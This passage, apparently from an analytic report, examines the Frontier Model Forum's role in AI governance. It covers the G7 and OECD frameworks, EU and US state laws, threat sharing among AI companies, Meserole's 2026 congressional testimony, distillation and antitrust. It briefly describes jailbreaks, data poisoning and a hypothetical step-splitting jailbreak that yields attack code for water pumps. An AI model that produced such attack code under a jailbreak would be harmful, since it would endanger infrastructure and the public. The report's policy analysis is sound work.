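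The G7, a group of large advanced economies, issued a voluntary code of conduct through its Hiroshima AI Process in October 2023, before the Seoul summit. The code sets out 11 actions for organisations developing advanced AI, including managing risks throughout a system's life, publicly reporting its limitations, securing it against theft, labelling AI-generated content, and protecting personal data and intellectual property. Several overlap with existing good practices that companies also endorsed at Seoul. The code covers more subjects than the Seoul thresholds, but does not require a company to say in advance what level of risk would be intolerable.

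In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, launched a framework for reporting on the code. Participants answer the same questions about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. The shared questions make companies easier to compare than separately designed frameworks do, but the companies still write their own answers.

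The Forum had little visible part in any of this. When it launched in 2023, it credited the G7's work in Hiroshima among several contributions it wanted to build on, in a passage that houuya's *AI Insights Frontier Model Forum* reproduces. It also attended a meeting of the OECD's AI governance group in June 2024. Its publications list contains no title about the Hiroshima process, and Meserole does not appear to have made a public statement on it.

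### When lawmakers adopt the template

At the June 2026 hearing where Meserole testified, Representative Delia Ramirez rejected voluntary pledges. She called for rules with real consequences and wanted companies to prove their systems are safe before release, according to the transcript from Hendrix. Her objection applies to the Seoul commitments, under which a company sets its own limit, tests its own model and decides whether the model has passed.

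A defender of the commitments can reply that they gave lawmakers examples to draw on. Before 2023 there were no frontier AI frameworks for a law to require, and by early 2025 a dozen had been published. The Forum anticipated part of this argument in its February 2025 brief on thresholds, which said that thresholds could support any outside oversight that might be needed, though the Forum did not ask for a law.

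Lawmakers have since adopted much of the template. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply, and its safety chapter asks them to write a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. Five Forum members signed and Meta refused, so the Forum's publications are not a reliable guide to what its members want from regulators. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start using fines to enforce the Act's requirements for these models.

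California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. A company that ignores its own framework therefore breaks the law as well as a promise. But developers still define the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenues above $500 million must register with the state and publish a framework. Part of the law's definition of a catastrophic risk is that it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. This is more specific than anything in the Seoul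 text. The Forum recommended using computing limits in a similar way, as a first filter, but a smaller model with dangerous capabilities could still fall outside the law.

Penalties can reach $1 million for a violation and $3 million for repeated violations, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). But the office that will oversee the companies made its first full-time appointment only in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). If the office cannot assess what companies send it, the state will have trouble telling whether a framework is careful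 or only well written.

The defender's reply therefore largely succeeds. Voluntary frameworks came first, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States then made very similar ones compulsory. Companies could no longer decline to publish a framework, as several Seoul signatories apparently had. But the laws leave the choice of thresholds to the companies, so the central objection to the Seoul commitments still applies.

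Illinois has gone further by requiring outside audits of developers' safety practices under SB 315, which starts in 2027. Ramirez called it the strongest AI bill in the country. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. An auditor can catch a company that ignores its own threshold, but needs some other standard to apply if the threshold itself is too lax.

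Meserole hopes that INCITS 594, the American project to standardise frontier frameworks, will help. In ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), he said it "will ensure that frontier AI risk management keeps pace with the technology itself". That is a lot to expect of a voluntary standard, which could settle how companies should measure and report a risk, but how much risk the public should accept is a political question. The Forum acknowledged in June 2025 that answering it required public debate and "appropriate governance structures" as well as technical work by developers.

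## Sharing threat information among companies and with government

Companies write safety frameworks for dangers they can foresee. When someone discovers a new way to misuse a model, other developers may not know that their own models have the same weakness, and officials may first hear about it from the news. Meserole has argued about this problem in more detail than about any other.

### The agreement among the members

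On 28 March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had agreed to warn one another about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, or data poisoning, in which somebody corrupts the material a model learns from;
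- threats, such as details of who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how;
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

Lawyers and technical experts from the companies spent about a year defining the scope and legal protections. In the meantime, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on how people were misusing its models, the Forum made sure that the right researchers at the other companies knew. In the announcement, Meserole called responsible disclosure "core to our mission" and said he hoped to build on the agreement to support collaboration beyond the members.

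The Forum has published only an outline of how member companies warn each other. A company that decides it has something worth sharing in one of the three categories sends it through a confidential system to teams working on the problem at other members. The Forum designed the system to protect intellectual property and keep the companies within antitrust law. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models or fixing holes in their own systems. The Forum's public descriptions leave out how quickly a company should send a warning, whether every member receives it, and what happens to a company that misuses it.

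Only the six members take part. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announced plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers and, as needed, to set up further channels that include governments. It also reported that members had exchanged all three kinds of information, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on dual-use prompts, which are questions that both a legitimate scientist and an attacker might ask.

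This is encouraging, because a company that shares its collection of jailbreaks gives up something useful to its competitors. But the update contains no count of warnings, no response times and no example of an attack that a warning prevented. It falls well short of the comprehensive data that Meserole and Byman wanted from Facebook in 2019. The Forum could publish totals without revealing anything dangerous.

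### One flaw, three procedures

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguished the three procedures in its title, which people often confuse.

Suppose a tester at one member company finds that splitting a request into harmless-looking steps gets its model to write attack code for the software that controls water pumps. No attacker has used the trick yet. The company tells the other members, which try it on their own models, and two of them find the same flaw and start fixing it. This kind of information sharing is voluntary and ongoing, and is meant to prevent harm.

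A month later, a criminal uses the trick on a model whose developer has not finished fixing the flaw, and shuts down a town's water supply. The developer closes the account, blocks the method and helps the utility find out what happened, perhaps with outside lawyers and forensic experts. This is incident response, which aims to contain the damage and recover from it.

If the law counts the attack as a reportable incident, the developer must also notify a designated authority within a set period. Incident reporting usually goes one way, from company to authority, and helps the authority oversee companies.

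The Forum argued that merging these procedures would weaken each of them. If the tester's first warning had counted as an incident report, the company might have held it back for legal review, and the other developers would have learned of the flaw later. If companies had to report every suspicious prompt, officials could miss the water attack among thousands of trivial cases. If a deadline required the developer to explain the cause before finding it, the developer would have to guess while still trying to stop the attacker. Even when a report is prompt and accurate, the authority that receives it needs people who can act on it.

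These are good reasons for having separate rules. However, the Forum also wrote that voluntary channels are generally better than formal reporting for near misses and early warning signs. Its own channel does not yet include government, so in this example officials might not learn of the flaw until the pumps had stopped. The Forum mentioned aviation as an industry to learn from, and American pilots can send confidential reports of near misses to a government agency, NASA, which removes identifying details before passing on the lessons. A voluntary system can therefore protect people who report problems and still share their warnings with government.

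Two days after publishing the brief, the Frontier Model Forum presented the same distinctions at a NIST workshop and wrote in its slides that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

### Meserole's argument to Congress

Meserole began his testimony to the House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 by claiming that recent progress had been predictable. He said that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, were roughly 60 per cent at the beginning of 2025, and that the leading models scored around 80 a year later. Mythos scored 93 per cent on the same test, above the forecast of 87. Meserole described a similar trend in finding real security flaws. In 2024, an AI agent found and patched a flaw in a common database during a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Researchers at Berkeley found 15 previously unknown flaws in the spring of 2025, and Google announced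 about 20 that summer.

Meserole argued that policymakers should not have been caught off guard by developments that experts could see coming. According to the transcript from Hendrix, he told the hearing that this was the third such surprise in three or four years, after the arrival of GPT and then of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that none of the three had surprised experts. He therefore called for closer channels between government and industry.

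The claim about the trend is mostly convincing. The forecast was slightly too high for the models available at the start of the year and slightly too low for Mythos, which is a good result for a prediction made a year ahead. But SWE-bench measures software engineering, not hacking, and the growth in real flaws found looks less smooth when Mythos is included. Cable told the same hearing that Anthropic had disclosed 1,500 vulnerabilities found with the model. Someone who had planned for 20 could reasonably be surprised by that number, although the counts come from different projects with different resources and don't form a proper series.

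It is less clear that weak channels for sharing information caused the surprise, since the evidence Meserole cites was public. Anybody could read the forecast, Google announced its results, and a government agency ran the 2024 contest. Officials had the information, but the government apparently had too few people who could see what it meant. Confidential briefings alone would not fix that. Meserole's own request for more testing expertise in government seems the better remedy.

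Representative Magaziner took a different lesson from Mythos. Anthropic had alerted the government and important technology companies before making the model widely available, and he said the country was lucky that it had. Without a mandatory process, he said, everyone was "just crossing our fingers" that the next developer would do the same. Magaziner was right about the limits of voluntary disclosure, because a better channel helps only if a company wants to give a warning. The surprise is therefore as good an argument for requiring disclosure as for improving the channels, but Meserole argued only for improving the channels.

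He asked policymakers to build on individual companies' existing agreements with government bodies such as CAISI, the Forum's agreement, and the older organisations through which industries exchange warnings about cyberattacks. He argued that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than starting new institutions. The Forum's experience supports him, since six companies that already worked together needed about a year to define what they could share. He has an interest in this approach because he runs the Forum, but he also recommended several channels that it does not control, and the practical argument is equally strong whoever makes it.

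Existing channels have gaps. Meserole considered small water, healthcare and local government operators especially vulnerable, and none of them belongs to the Forum. ProMarket described plans for a new centre that would share warnings about AI security across critical infrastructure sectors. The centre seems worth having even though it would be a new institution, and the Forum has itself proposed additional channels.

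Meserole also wanted channels to favour "signal rather than volume", meaning information that somebody can act on. This is sensible, because analysts who receive too many warnings will miss the important ones. But the company that holds the information decides what counts as signal. Other members can notice an omission only if they find the same problem themselves, and the Forum's published terms do not provide for outside checks. An auditor with access to a company's internal records could compare what the company found with what it shared.

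Finally, he asked for clarity about what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export control law, and about how government will treat sensitive information they share voluntarily, including when the public could obtain it. A company will hesitate to give an agency a working attack method if somebody could later get it through a records request. The Commerce Department's response to the alleged jailbreak of Fable 5, eight days after the hearing, gave companies another reason to hesitate before volunteering information about jailbreaks.

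Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told the hearing that the National Security Agency had kept software vulnerabilities secret so that it could exploit them, and that hostile actors later used some of them, including EternalBlue. He warned that the new executive order did not prevent the government from doing the same with flaws it learned about through early access to models. Meserole's request would protect companies from careless disclosure by the government, but people who use the vulnerable software also need a rule about when the government must tell them about flaws.

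### Copying models

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation. Distillation is training a "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher". It has many legitimate uses, but becomes adversarial when someone does it on a large scale in violation of the terms of service of the company that owns the teacher. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026) said that Chinese state media took the Bloomberg report as evidence of American anxiety about China's progress.

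Meserole was concerned about security because a student model can acquire much of a teacher model's ability without its safeguards. A foreign government could use the student model for cyberattacks, and criminals could use it too if its developer released it openly. He told the hearing that the gap between leading American and foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to about 4–6 months, and that he did not think the growth of distillation was unrelated. That is plausible, though foreign developers' own research could also explain some of the change.

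Sharing helps here because each company sees only part of the activity. But Meserole said the Forum had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it, because of antitrust concerns. The distinction makes sense because companies that agree to cut off the same customers may be organising a boycott, not just exchanging facts about suspicious patterns. A company can still act alone. Sandra Joyce of Google told the hearing that in January her company had taken down a network that more than 500 threat actors were using, partly for distillation.

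Distillation is an easy case for cooperation because the companies lose money from it. American authorities put the lost revenue at billions of dollars a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. The security risk is also real. But when Meserole asked for legal guidance, he singled out only distillation as an especially valuable subject, and preventing it serves both his members' profits and public safety.

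They can also conflict. A company might discover, three weeks before a launch, that its new model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and that a proper fix would take three months. The agreement covers capabilities of concern, so it would cover this one. Other developers and the government would benefit from knowing, but if the company told them, it might lose its lead over competitors or face pressure to delay. Under a voluntary agreement, the company decides whether to tell anyone. Successful cooperation against distillation is poor evidence of what it would do, and cases like this are the best argument for a legal duty to disclose.

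### The antitrust question

Meserole had good grounds for complaining about unclear law. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, the antitrust agencies withdrew the government's 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them, as CEI, a free-market advocacy group, pointed out. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026 and were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). According to a Lawfare essay, the mere perception of legal risk can stop cautious companies from cooperating on safety.

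In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a bill to deal with this. It would create an affirmative defence, which would let a company that is sued escape liability by proving that it was collaborating in good faith and only to address an AI security risk. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Senator Schiff's office, 2026) gave distillation as a main reason for the bill, and noted that existing law protects sharing information about cyber threats but has no equivalent for AI threats. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported the bill as a way to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work. Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, at least for a time, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense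 bill* (Gold, 2026).

The debate then moved from sharing warnings to slowing development. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to restrain progress, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The plaintiffs did not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

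The suit offers only limited support for Meserole's request. It concerns an alleged agreement to offer customers less, while a warning about a jailbreak should improve every company's product. The plaintiffs also still have to prove that there was an agreement. But a few public statements led to a proposed nationwide class action in under a week, so the companies' lawyers will probably remain wary of private meetings between competitors.

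Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin, which shows that even the Forum's founders disagree about how serious the legal obstacle is. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later dismissed the campaign as "moat-digging", an attempt by the leading companies to protect their position, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

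Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes one who warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure and lost. A third wanted the government to regulate AI developers in advance, arguing that their behaviour had shown they could not be relied on to put safety first.

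The Chamber had asked about coordinated slowdowns, which are much harder to defend than sharing threat information. If most of these experts thought existing law could handle slowdowns, the case for exempting sharing looks weak. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also argued that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Meserole's position holds up well against this evidence because he asked Congress for clear guidance, never for an exemption.

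Several of the experts recommended a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. This would suit the Forum's problem with distillation, because its members could describe what they want to do together and ask for an answer without waiting for Congress to pass a bill.
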